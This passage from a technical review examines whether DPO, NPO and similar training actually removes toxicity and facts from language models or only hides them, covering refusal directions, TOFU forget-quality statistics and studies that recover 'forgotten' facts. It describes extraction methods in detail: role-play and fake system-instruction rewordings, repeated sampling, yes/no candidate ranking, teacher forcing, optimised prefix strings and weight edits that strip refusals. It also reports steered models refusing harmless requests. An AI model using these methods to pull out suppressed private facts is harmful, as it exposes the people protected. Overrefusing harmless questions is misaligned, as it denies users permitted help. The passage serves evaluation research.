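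The offset comes from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors moved in the direction opposite to the offset, but GPT-2's version of g gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation instead of exactly zero. Multiplying a vector by a negative number reverses its direction, so thousands of inactive neurons can each push the stream slightly in the direction of the offset.

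Some of the model's predictions show how shallow the change was. After "Holy", the original GPT-2 continued with an expletive and the trained model continued with "cow", but the expletive was still among the trained model's five most likely next tokens. The same was true of the other two prompts that the paper prints. When Lee and colleagues made just seven of the toxic neurons easier to trigger, the score returned to 0.458.

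They suspect the changes are small because DPO penalises drift from the reference model. This is plausible, since training that keeps a model close to its original behaviour is unlikely to remove much of what produces that behaviour. But they did not test this by training a model without the penalty.

### Small shifts across all the neurons

Later work changed this account considerably. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B as well as GPT-2 medium. Andrew Lee, first author on the earlier paper, also co-wrote this one.

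They tested how much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons could explain on their own. In each pre-DPO model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average post-DPO values and changed nothing else. In GPT-2 medium, this lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO itself lowered it to 0.210. (These scores come from a different toxicity classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used.) The toxic neurons thus accounted for 24 per cent of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The share was 16.5 per cent in Mistral, 3.1 per cent in Llama and 2.5 per cent in Gemma.

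The rest came from small activation shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction, and nearly all the others contributed more. DPO's effect was the net result of these opposing changes, which largely cancelled out.

Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that helped reduce toxicity into four groups, based on whether a neuron's value vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether its activation before DPO was positive or negative. The table gives each group's share of these neurons.

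| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Effect of DPO on activation | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| toward toxicity | positive | lowers it | 6.9% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| toward toxicity | negative | lowers it | 39.1% | 24.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| away from toxicity | positive | raises it | 3.2% | 24.6% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| away from toxicity | negative | raises it | 50.9% | 25.5% | 28.6% | 29.8% |

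Before training, the neurons in the last row added a little toxicity, because a negative multiple of a vector that points away from toxicity points toward it. Raising their activations reduces that contribution. Lee and colleagues had considered only neurons of the kind in the top row.

Two yes-or-no properties always give four combinations, so the existence of four groups is not a finding. It is more informative that no group alone could match DPO's reduction in toxicity. In Llama, giving the neurons in the top row their post-DPO activations lowered toxicity only from 0.496 to 0.488. Doing the same for all four groups lowered it to 0.278, close to DPO's 0.241. In GPT-2 and Mistral, the four groups together reduced toxicity more than DPO had, probably because the test left out the neurons that DPO had shifted toward more toxicity.

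Yang and colleagues also imitated DPO without any training. They changed the activations of 55 per cent of Llama's neurons by 1 per cent each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. This gave the same toxicity score as DPO, though the text matched the reference passages somewhat less well. The result is good evidence that many tiny shifts are enough to reduce toxicity as much as DPO does.

Both papers conclude that DPO hardly changes the weights, that the toxic value vectors survive and that the training masks an ability without removing it. They disagree about how the masking works. Lee and colleagues argue that the spread-out changes shift the residual stream so that it activates a few toxic neurons less. Yang and colleagues argue that the changes mostly reduce toxicity directly, because each neuron adds slightly less toxicity to the stream or slightly more of its opposite.

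The experiment with seven neurons is consistent with the later account, because amplifying a few toxic neurons can bring toxicity back even if quietening them was only a small part of how DPO reduced it. But the later account makes a permanent change harder to achieve, since toxicity doesn't depend on a few neurons that a developer could try deleting.

### From toxic language to stored facts

These results concern toxicity, which is a style of output, so they don't establish what happens to facts. A model can avoid abuse by choosing any of many polite words, but to forget Basil's birthplace it has to lose one particular association while keeping the birthplaces of other authors.

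In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tried to reduce toxicity with a training objective designed to remove hazardous knowledge. Toxicity fell by only 2 to 3 per cent, compared with 6 to 24 per cent for an objective that was built for toxicity and acts on several layers at once. They also found that the direction representing toxicity in Llama-3.1-8B changes from layer to layer, with a cosine similarity below 0.5 between most pairs of layers. The failed transfer could also mean that the objective was weak, and their own version for knowledge did badly on Llama. Still, it would be rash to assume that a result about toxicity carries over to biographies.

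Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested directly whether unlearning alters a stored fact or how the model retrieves it. They chose ten well-known concepts for each of two models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, following earlier work that had tried to make a model forget Harry Potter. They took the texts for these concepts from the models' pre-training data or a replica of it. They used two unlearning methods, DPO and Gradient Difference, the second of which raises the ordinary training loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.

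They then put parts of the original model back into the unlearned one, five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far its output returned to normal. In one test they restored the value vectors, which many researchers regard as the main store of facts. In another they restored the activations that multiply those vectors, and in a third the output of attention. Their measure was

recovery = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring)

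The error is the average squared difference between the model's logits and the original model's, over the next 30 tokens of replies to questions about the concept. If unlearning produced an error of 4 and restoring a component cut it to 0.4, recovery would be 0.9.

When Hong and colleagues restored the value vectors, recovery stayed below 0.001 in both models, whichever layers they tried. Restoring attention in the deeper layers raised it above 0.4, and restoring the activations of the last two or three layers raised it to 0.8 or more. Restoring attention and activations together raised it to a peak above 0.9. The researchers conclude that unlearning by fine-tuning leaves the stored knowledge in place and changes how the model retrieves it.

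The high scores show that the unlearned model's lower layers don't prevent recovery, but not that those layers still supply the fact. The restored activations come from a run of the original model, so they may already contain its answer, and copying them into the network's top layers is almost certain to move the output toward the original model's.

The near-zero score for the value vectors is more informative, because it means that changes to those vectors in any five layers can't explain the altered output. But if the effect were spread thinly over the whole network, as in the toxicity experiments, restoring five layers might recover very little even though the changes mattered together. In Lee and colleagues' account, tiny shifts in value vectors moved the residual stream. The experiment depends on separating where a fact is stored from how the model reaches it, but the two may not be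 so distinct.

*Unlearners Can Lie* also found that models fine-tuned to say "I don't know" still answered many of the same questions correctly when questioned in another way. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) found that patterns in a model's activations after unlearning correlate with how recoverable the knowledge is.

If training mainly changes the route to a fact, it should also disturb other facts that use the same route. Hong and colleagues found signs of this with five fine-tuning methods, including DPO and NPO. The more a model's answers about the target concept changed, the more its answers to unrelated questions changed. A knowledge-editing method, which alters selected feed-forward weights, disturbed unrelated answers less.

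These were famous subjects that appeared many times in the models' pre-training data. A few passes of fine-tuning added Basil's biography to its model, and a network may store such late additions differently. Hong and colleagues also measured whether logits returned to their old values, a broader question than whether one particular fact came back.

### The refusal direction

A model that has learned to refuse must represent internally that a request is one to refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a simple form of this representation in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, one direction in the residual stream largely governed whether it refused. Removing that component stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request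 for three benefits of yoga, which one model declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The direction works like a signal that the reply should be a refusal, and it carries no information about any subject. The model can combine this signal with whatever it knows about the question, so it could keep a fact and still refuse to state it.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared facts and refusals in the same models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. To locate facts, they gave a model pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied the internal state at one layer and token from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". They repeated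 this at every layer and token to map where the relevant knowledge is stored.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The calculation set the weaker half of the range of values to zero, which may have raised the correlations, but the largest effects were clearly in the same places. The refusal direction, by contrast, differed between the two versions. The post-trained model's direction also worked in the base model, but the base model's direction had only limited effect on the post-trained model.

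Post-training can therefore create a new refusal mechanism while leaving the locations of facts almost unchanged. But Du and colleagues studied general post-training, which wasn't intended to remove facts about cities. Training against one particular fact might change its representation more. What is stored at a location can also change even if the location doesn't, and Du and colleagues found that post-training added new representations of knowledge alongside the old ones.

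### How the training method shapes refusal

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The first was fine-tuning on suitable answers, and the second added written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful. The third was ORPO, which learns from preference pairs, as DPO does, but needs no reference model.

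In all three models, the refusal directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-based training. By this measure, learning from preference pairs changed the refusal direction less than adding explanations did.

The components that most influenced refusal also varied. In Llama, after plain fine-tuning, the most influential component was a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up attention, which worked against refusal. Under the other two methods, this head had less influence and feed-forward layers had more. Under ORPO, the effect was spread across several feed-forward layers. In Gemma, plain fine-tuning and ORPO both spread refusal fairly evenly over the components tested. In Qwen, feed-forward layers had the most influence under every method. A description of how preference training implements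 refusal in one model family may therefore not apply to another.

ORPO made the models hardest to trick. On adversarial prompts, attacks on Llama succeeded 22 per cent of the time after ORPO, compared with 48 per cent after plain fine-tuning and 45 per cent after reasoning-based training. For Gemma, the figures were 3, 44 and 39 per cent. But the ORPO models also refused about a third of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, while Gemma with reasoning-based training refused fewer than 1 per cent of them.

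Nguyen and colleagues also pushed the models' activations toward refusal to test how closely refusal was tied to general knowledge. In Llama after plain fine-tuning, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 35.5 per cent to zero, while in Gemma it stayed between 53 and 55 per cent. They suggest that refusal and factual recall overlap in Llama, particularly in the feed-forward layers. If the same holds for refusals about private facts, the training might damage other knowledge in one model but have little effect on it in another.

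The comparison is less controlled than it was meant to be. The two fine-tuning methods used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, whereas ORPO, which needs paired responses, used 11,179 prompts from the safety dataset. Some of ORPO's distinctive behaviour may come from that difference. For Gemma, the ranking of the most important components after ORPO also changed a good deal when the researchers resampled the test prompts. ORPO also lacks DPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model, which Lee and colleagues thought kept the weight changes small.

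### More than one kind of refusal

A single direction also doesn't fully account for refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected 11 sets of prompts that call for refusal for different reasons. They included requests for help with crimes, requests missing essential information, requests that treated the model as if it had a body, and requests for things it couldn't do. Each set yielded its own direction. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were nearly at right angles. Safety refusals clustered together, apart from refusals over missing information or ability.

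Pushing a model along any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect on how often it refused. In Gemma, refusals rose to between 92 and 100 per cent for harmful prompts and between 93 and 100 per cent for harmless ones. The wording of the refusals varied more from one direction to another. One direction produced reminders that the model isn't human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others produced moral judgements or legal disclaimers. At these strengths the models refused almost everything, so there was little room for refusal rates to differ between directions.

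To explain the similarity, Joad and colleagues broke the activations down into simpler features. They found a small core of features that many kinds of refusal share, and a longer list specific to one reason or style. Suppressing the direction associated with safety removed most safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the prompts in the sets about missing information or ability.

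*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two related results. Wollschläger and colleagues found that families of directions, which they picture as cones, can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (not the team behind DOOR) found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model tricked into answering may still represent the request as harmful.

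A trained "I don't know" about Basil doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It is worded like a refusal for lack of information, but its purpose is closer to a safety refusal's, since the model may well have the answer. None of the 11 sets covered a model taught to withhold a particular fact. Such a refusal might draw on the shared core, or the training might produce a narrower mechanism that responds only to Basil's name and the familiar form of the question.

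## Asking for the same fact in a different form

If a model's refusal depends on the familiar wording of a question, the model may answer when the question is reworded. Researchers have tried rewording questions, offering the model candidate answers, and sampling many replies to the same question. Some of the models they tested had already scored well on forget quality, TOFU's main measure of forgetting.

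### How forget quality works

Forget quality starts from the truth ratio, which Maini and colleagues calculate for every question q in the forget set:

R = average of p(false answer | q)^(1/length) ÷ p(true answer | q)^(1/length)

Length is the number of tokens, so each term is a typical probability per token and long answers are not at a disadvantage. The average covers five false answers that GPT-4 wrote on the same template as the true one. The true answer is a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence in the training data, and a model could stop favouring that sentence but still favour other wordings of the same fact.

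Suppose a model trained on Basil's biography gives the paraphrased birthplace a typical per-token probability of 0.6 and the false versions 0.3, for a truth ratio of 0.5. A retain-only model might give 0.33 and 0.3, a ratio of about 0.9, which is a little below 1 because the surname is a clue to the right answer. Unlearning should raise the first model's ratio to about 0.9, but no higher.

The next step compares the two models over the whole forget set. For each model, one plots the share of questions whose truth ratio falls below each possible value x. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then takes the largest gap between the two curves:

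D = max over x of |F_unlearned(x) − F_retain-only(x)|

If 26 of the unlearned model's 40 ratios and 21 of the retain-only model's 40 lie below 0.7, and the gap between the curves is smaller everywhere else, D is 5/40. The forget quality is the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. For 5/40 it is 0.919.

A high p-value counts as success here, unlike in most research. A score of 0.919 means only that a gap of this size would not be unusual between two models that behave alike, not that the model has forgotten 92 per cent of the information.

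### Why 40 questions are too few

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists if the test would miss a large one. With 40 questions, the test detects a difference only when the gap reaches 13 questions, about a third of the set. A gap of 12 gives a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 400 questions, the test detects a gap of about 10 per cent. The 40 questions also concern only two authors, so they provide less independent information than 40 unrelated questions would.

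The small test can still detect an attempt that fails badly. All four methods that Maini and colleagues first tried failed it, and their Llama models never scored above 0.01.

In August 2026, Gupta and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft measured the forget quality of six methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO are the preference losses described earlier. RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, trains the model so that text from the forget set produces scrambled internal activations. ICUL and SPUL change the prompt and leave the weights as they are. The third column of the table shows the gap calculated from each score.

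| Method | Forget quality, 40 questions | Largest gap, in questions | Forget quality, 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 3 | 0.984 |
| NPO | 0.919 | 5 | 0.942 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 5 | 0.994 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 6 | 0.581 |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 8 | 0.006 |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 9 | 0.001 |

On the small set, the results for RMU and NPO differ by a single question. ICUL and SPUL passed on that set with gaps of 20 and 22.5 per cent, then failed on 400 questions with smaller gaps of about 12 and 14 per cent. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these two methods get worse as the forget set grows. But the larger test can also detect smaller gaps, and that alone could explain much of the change from passing to failing.

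The three preference losses also did well on 400 questions, where NPO's 0.942 corresponds to a gap of about 4 per cent. That is much better evidence that models trained with them resemble a retain-only model. But forget quality is based only on the probabilities the models assign to some prepared answers to the original questions, not on replies they write themselves.

### Eight kinds of reworded question

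Gupta and colleagues did examine replies for the four methods that change the weights, but only in the models that had unlearned two authors, because the procedure is resource-intensive. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, rewrote each of the 40 questions in eight ways. When an attempt failed, it changed the wording and tried again. A judge model, fine-tuned on TOFU, scored every reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the reference answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

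| Kind of question | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to play a role | 75.0% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Claims a legitimate purpose | 82.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Imitates a system instruction | 87.5% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Asks directly | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Sets up a hypothetical | 80.0% | 77.5% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| Multiple choice | 47.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
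| Asks for structured reasoning | 60.0% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 82.5% |
| Gives a text to complete | 72.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Mean of all eight kinds | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |

The study reports a rate of 87.5 per cent for an "unprotected base model" but never defines that model. It is presumably the TOFU-trained model before unlearning. If it were Llama before any TOFU training, a model that had never encountered the authors in TOFU would have leaked more than all the others, and the scores would mean very little.

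Microsoft's post about the study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. That gap probably exists, but the averages are a poor measure of its size. Taken at face value, they suggest that unlearning barely reduced what a determined questioner could get.

The rewording may explain little of the result. The direct questions add little to the originals beyond an instruction to answer fully, yet they leaked about as often as the elaborate framings. The unmodified English questions might have leaked at a similar rate, but Gupta and colleagues did not use the same judge to score the answers to them.

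### What the judge counted as a leak

One member of the team checked ten replies by hand without seeing the automatic scores. The replies came from all four methods and all eight kinds of question. The human verdict matched the automatic one on seven of the ten.

The disagreements are more serious than one would expect from the number. The SimNPO model's reply to a question about Basil's parents described his father as an architect and his mother as a journalist. Both are wrong, but the judge scored the reply 0.739. On another question, an AltPO reply matched the reference answer word for word but scored only 0.412. No threshold could classify both replies correctly, so moving it from 0.2 would not solve the problem. Another correct reply scored 0.190 and counted as safe.

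To support the judge, Gupta and colleagues report that its scores correlate at 0.924 with ordinary word overlap across all 1,280 replies. But word overlap has a similar weakness. TOFU's answers are full sentences in which only a few words contain the secret, so a reply can repeat most of the sentence and still get the fact wrong. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found in *Leak@k* that word overlap gives such replies misleadingly high scores.

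A retain-only model would also invent an answer about the parents. Testing one as a control would have shown how often the judge mistakes invention for leakage, but Gupta and colleagues used theirs only to calculate forget quality. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports testing it on the eight kinds of question. Its leakage rate might be 10 per cent or 60 per cent, and NPO's 72.8 per cent would mean something different in each case.

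The answers to some of the questions are easy to guess. One question is about Basil's gender. Another is about how a second author's LGBTQ+ identity has influenced his work. The model replied that his books explore identity and inclusivity, and the human checker called this a partial leak, although the question supplies most of the answer. Basil's surname even suggests the answer in the study's main example, where the SimNPO model gives Kuwait City as his birthplace.

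Other replies are hard to explain as guesses. The AltPO model's output included the claim that Basil had won the Prix Goncourt, and the NPO model reproduced a long sentence about how the other author's parents had shaped his style. Models with a forget quality of 0.919 clearly still held at least some facts.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, give another reason for a control. They turned TOFU into multiple-choice questions and trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on some of its fictitious authors. The model's accuracy also rose on questions about authors it had never encountered. The biographies share patterns, so training on the retain set alone can improve a model's accuracy on the forget set.

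Their other concern is that the test itself may supply the answers. Earlier researchers had placed an automatically optimised string of 100 tokens before each question in a test of hazardous biology knowledge, and an unlearned model then got nearly 55 per cent right. The test has about 1,300 questions with four options each. Feng and colleagues estimate that storing that many correct answers takes

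1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

So the string could in principle contain the answers. To check this in practice, they optimised a string on a model that had memorised the test. Putting this string before the questions raised the score of an ordinary model, which had not memorised them, from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. The model that reworded questions for Gupta and colleagues had not been trained on TOFU, so it could not pass on answers in this way. But it retried after failures, and retrying also raises the score of a model that is only guessing. A model with a 30 per cent chance of triggering the judge on each attempt would have an 83 per cent chance of triggering it at least once in five attempts.

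### Plain translation

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them without adversarial framing. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95 per cent) counted as leaks. The rate was 10 per cent in German, 5 per cent in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

The 2.95 per cent figure is not good evidence that translation fails to recover facts. Instead of using the judge, the study counted a reply as a leak if its word overlap with the reference answer was above 0.3. Gupta and colleagues do not say whether the replies were translated back into English first. If they were not, a correct answer in Arabic would share almost no words with the English reference. The rates were also nearly identical for all four methods within each language, which would be odd if they reflected what each method had removed. Gupta and colleagues warn against comparing the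 2.95 per cent directly with the adversarial results.

### Asking the same question many times

Most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the likeliest token. Deployed chatbots usually sample, so an unlikely answer will sometimes appear. Reisizadeh and colleagues measured what happens when someone keeps asking. Their metric, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k replies:

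leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

Each S is the leakage score of one reply. If a reply either leaks or doesn't, this is simply the probability of at least one leak in k attempts. To estimate it, they generate n replies to a question, count the c that leak, and calculate how often a random selection of k would include one of them:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 10 of 200 replies leak the information, one reply picked at random has a 5 per cent chance of leaking it, but a random selection of 20 has a 66 per cent chance of including at least one leak.

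On TOFU, they used a small Llama model that had to forget 20 authors. A separate language model, trained to recognise implication, judged whether each reply implied the true answer. They also gave the same test to a retain-only model, which Gupta and colleagues did not do. The table shows results from sampling across the model's full range of possible tokens. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, and RULE is their own method.

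| Model | 1 reply | 16 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Retain-only | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Even the retain-only model in the second row, which never saw these authors, gave the true answer within 128 attempts for 62 per cent of the questions. Without that comparison, NPO would look like an almost complete failure. NPO's rate was about 12 percentage points higher than the retain-only model's, which suggests that some knowledge survived. At 128 attempts, NPO had reduced the original model's rate a little over halfway to the retain-only level.

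A model can give the correct answer by accident. One question, based on a news story, was which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. The answer is 669. A model that had never read the article produced 669 in one of 64 attempts, presumably because a number close to 666 is a natural guess.

Reisizadeh and colleagues say that nearly all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. Their table supports a weaker claim, at least on TOFU, because BLUR-NPO leaked less than the retain-only model, which was trained without the data to be forgotten. RULE repeatedly samples the model during training and adds any leaking replies to the forget set. It almost eliminates leaks, though it goes too far if the retain-only model is the standard.

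How much a model leaks depends heavily on the sampling settings. One common setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the most likely tokens that together make up a given share of the probability. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly increased with more attempts, even at a high temperature, which makes sampling more random. With top-p at 1.0, it rose steeply. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that once the model produces the first sensitive token, it assigns very high probability to the rest. We would expect this if training had mainly made the opening of the answer less likely.

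### Recognising an answer without stating it

Someone who suspects the answer can ask the model to confirm it. Proud and Fram (2026) tried this in November 2026 in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, using two versions of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to refuse certain geography questions. The models were supposed to name a plausible but wrong place if an attacker disabled the refusal. Both refused all 159 test questions, such as one asking for the capital of Canada.

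Proud and Fram then had a much weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B, propose candidates such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa. For each one they asked the refusing model whether it was the capital, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No":

score(c) = log p(Yes | q, c) − log p(No | q, c)

The candidate with the highest score was taken as the model's choice. When the true answer was among the candidates, the refusing models chose it 90.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 96.2 per cent for the original Qwen3-8B. The refusal training therefore left most of the ability to recognise these facts intact.

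The procedure gave an attacker no advantage here. Across all 159 questions, including those where the correct answer was not among the candidates, the refusing models chose correctly 83.7 per cent of the time. The weak model's most frequent answer was right 85.2 per cent of the time, so an attacker would have done slightly better using the weak model alone. But capitals are common knowledge. For a private fact, the weak model would have no basis for picking the right candidate, while an attacker could still give the refusing model a list of cities to choose from.

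Proud and Fram had looked at some of the 159 facts while planning the experiment, so the test was not fully independent of the planning. Computing the scores also requires access to the model's probabilities, and the model might have refused to say "Yes" in an ordinary chat. Proud and Fram don't describe the refusal training as preference optimisation, so the result may not carry over exactly to DPO.

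The same thing happened with RMU, which does not aim for a refusal. Eight runs that edited a deep layer of Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B cut accuracy at ranking possible completions to 47–60 per cent, but ranking candidates by the probability of "Yes" still found the true answer every time. All the RMU settings also did more damage to other abilities than Proud and Fram had allowed.

Another experiment used invented facts about film directors. Five models had been trained to refuse questions about these facts, with an added defence meant to mislead attackers about the refusal direction. Proud and Fram edited the weights to remove the refusal behaviour, and refusals fell from at least 98.6 per cent of replies to at most 3.1 per cent. The models then named the right director for 0 to 46.4 per cent of questions, compared with 56.5 to 61.1 per cent for refusal-trained models without the extra defence.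 When choosing among four directors, the five models ranked the right one first 94 to 99 per cent of the time.

Proud and Fram list three limits on their evidence for the apparently large gap between producing and recognising a fact. They measured the two abilities on different questions. They also accepted only attacks that kept recognition at 90 per cent or higher, so the recognition figure was high partly because of this selection. Finally, they designed the attack to remove refusals, not to recover facts, so a different attack might have restored the missing answers.

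Ordinary chat models show a similar split without any unlearning. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that two such models answered multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects about equally well whether or not they refused the open-ended versions. This seems to conflict with Gupta and colleagues, who found that multiple-choice questions drew out the least information. But the one multiple-choice example in Gupta and colleagues' audit offers no options and asks for a summary of possible answers. Their judge also scored the text of replies, while Epifantsev and colleagues checked only which letter the model chose.

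### Refusals compared with invented answers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, compared how well models trained on different targets resist attempts to extract the facts. They conclude that preference-based methods are more robust than refusal-based ones, by which they mean ordinary fine-tuning on "I don't know" and similar replies. Their preference-based group includes NPO and a version of DPO whose preferred answers are invented facts. They did not test DPO with a refusal as the preferred answer, so we can infer little from their conclusion about using preference optimisation to teach refusals.

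The clearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained Llama-3-8B to forget 30 real people from the RWKU benchmark and then tested it on ten of them. Before unlearning, the overlap between the model's short answers and the true ones was 0.794. Refusal training lowered it to 0.456, but adding an instruction to act as a completely obedient agent raised it to 0.805, so the refusals had hidden the facts without making them hard to retrieve. DPO training with invented answers left the overlap higher, at 0.588, but the most successful of seven extraction techniques raised it only to 0.673.

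NPO does not fit the conclusion. The model trained with NPO had an overlap of 0.869 before any extraction attempt, higher than the untreated model's, so it had apparently forgotten nothing. On a second model, Phi-3-mini, every method left the overlap above its original level, so comparing how well the methods resist extraction is pointless there.

There was little difference on TOFU either. After unlearning ten authors, the refusal-trained model's overlap rose from 0.212 to at most 0.317, and NPO's from 0.264 to 0.304. The model scored 0.732 before unlearning. Chen and colleagues suggest that unlearning worked better on TOFU because the training had access to the same questions that taught the model the facts, which is rarely possible with real people. Some of their techniques put related questions and answers into the prompt, which may supply information as well as uncover it. They did not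 run a retain-only model.

They also describe a weakness that invented answers share with refusals. A model trained to forget Harry Potter said the series had no headmaster of Hogwarts, but when asked who Albus Dumbledore was, it replied that he was the headmaster of Hogwarts. Its training replaced names in the text rather than using preference pairs, but a preference pair also trains an answer to a question asked in only one direction.

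Refusal training again looked worse with repeated sampling than with single replies. On the same ten TOFU authors, Chen and colleagues drew 50 replies per question at a high temperature. The refusal-trained model's average overlap was 0.195, lower than NPO's 0.251, but its best reply to each question averaged 0.675, against 0.501 for NPO. Picking the best reply requires knowing the true answer, which an attacker would not. An attacker might instead collect the replies that weren't refusals and choose among them with yes-or-no questions, as in the geography experiment.

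## Detecting leftover facts in probabilities and activations, and restoring them by training

Even fifty replies to a question are only a sample of what a model tends to write. Someone who has the weights can test for a fact even when the model refuses to give it. They can measure the probability the model assigns to the true answer, look for traces of the fact in its activations, or train it a little more and see whether the fact reappears in its replies.

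### Scoring the true answer token by token

In a procedure called teacher forcing, software gives the model the beginning of the true answer and records the probability the model assigns to the next token of that answer. It then adds that token and repeats the step. Because the software supplies every token, the model cannot output a refusal.

Measuring the probability of each word in an answer can expose a refusal that only blocks the start. If training has made "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in" unlikely without changing the rest of the sentence, the probabilities will be low at the start and high at the city.

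*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found a similar imbalance in trained models. It split answers about authors' full names into stock wording, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. As unlearning went on, the stock wording lost more probability than the names did. The questions and answers in the forget set share a rigid form, and the training mostly made that form less likely.

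Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, compared token scores with visible output. They taught 60 fictional authors, each with a distinctive phrase, to a version of Qwen-7B that writes out its reasoning before answering, then applied NPO. Each test supplied the first six tokens of a phrase and checked whether the model completed it. The share of completed phrases fell from 1.00 to 0.60. It was 0.37 when the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with a short neutral sentence, and 0.20 with no reasoning. Yet under teacher forcing, the true next token still ranked first in 0.90 to 1.00 of cases.

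The two results differ less than they appear to. The model completes a phrase only if every remaining token ranks first. If 15 tokens remained and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of ranking first, the model would complete only about 21 per cent of the phrases. NPO had also weakened the phrases somewhat. With the neutral sentence in place, a true token typically had a probability of about 0.78, compared with at least 0.98 before unlearning.

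Li and colleagues call the token scores a sanity check, and don't treat them as evidence that the weights retain the phrases. A high score can have other causes. For instance, almost any model will rank "City" highly after "born in Kuwait". They had no baseline that paired one author's opening with another author's continuation, or that scored authors the model had never learned. Without such baselines, or a retain-only model, nobody can tell how much of the 0.90 comes from memory. NPO's results also varied with the random seed. In a second run, the model given the neutral sentence still completed every phrase.

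### Splitting what a probe finds into unlearned and residual knowledge

Lee and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect toxicity. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, also trained probes, to tell from a model's activations whether a question came from the forget set. They did this before and after unlearning, and asked how much of the signal the two versions of the model shared.

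Let Y be the label "forget set or not", B the activations before unlearning and U the activations afterwards. The mutual information I(Y; B) is the number of bits that B reveals about Y. It has two parts:

I(Y; B) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

Unlearned knowledge is information found only in the original model's activations, while residual knowledge is information found in the activations of both the original and unlearned models. Suppose half the test questions come from the forget set, so a label showing whether a question belongs to that set carries one bit of information. The original model's activations identify the label for every question. The unlearned model's activations identify it for one question in four and provide no information about it for the others. Residual knowledge is then 0.25 bits, and unlearned knowledge is 0.75 bits.

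To estimate the shared part, Goel and colleagues trained one probe on each version and penalised them for disagreeing:

residual knowledge = H(Y) − average prediction error of the two agreeing probes

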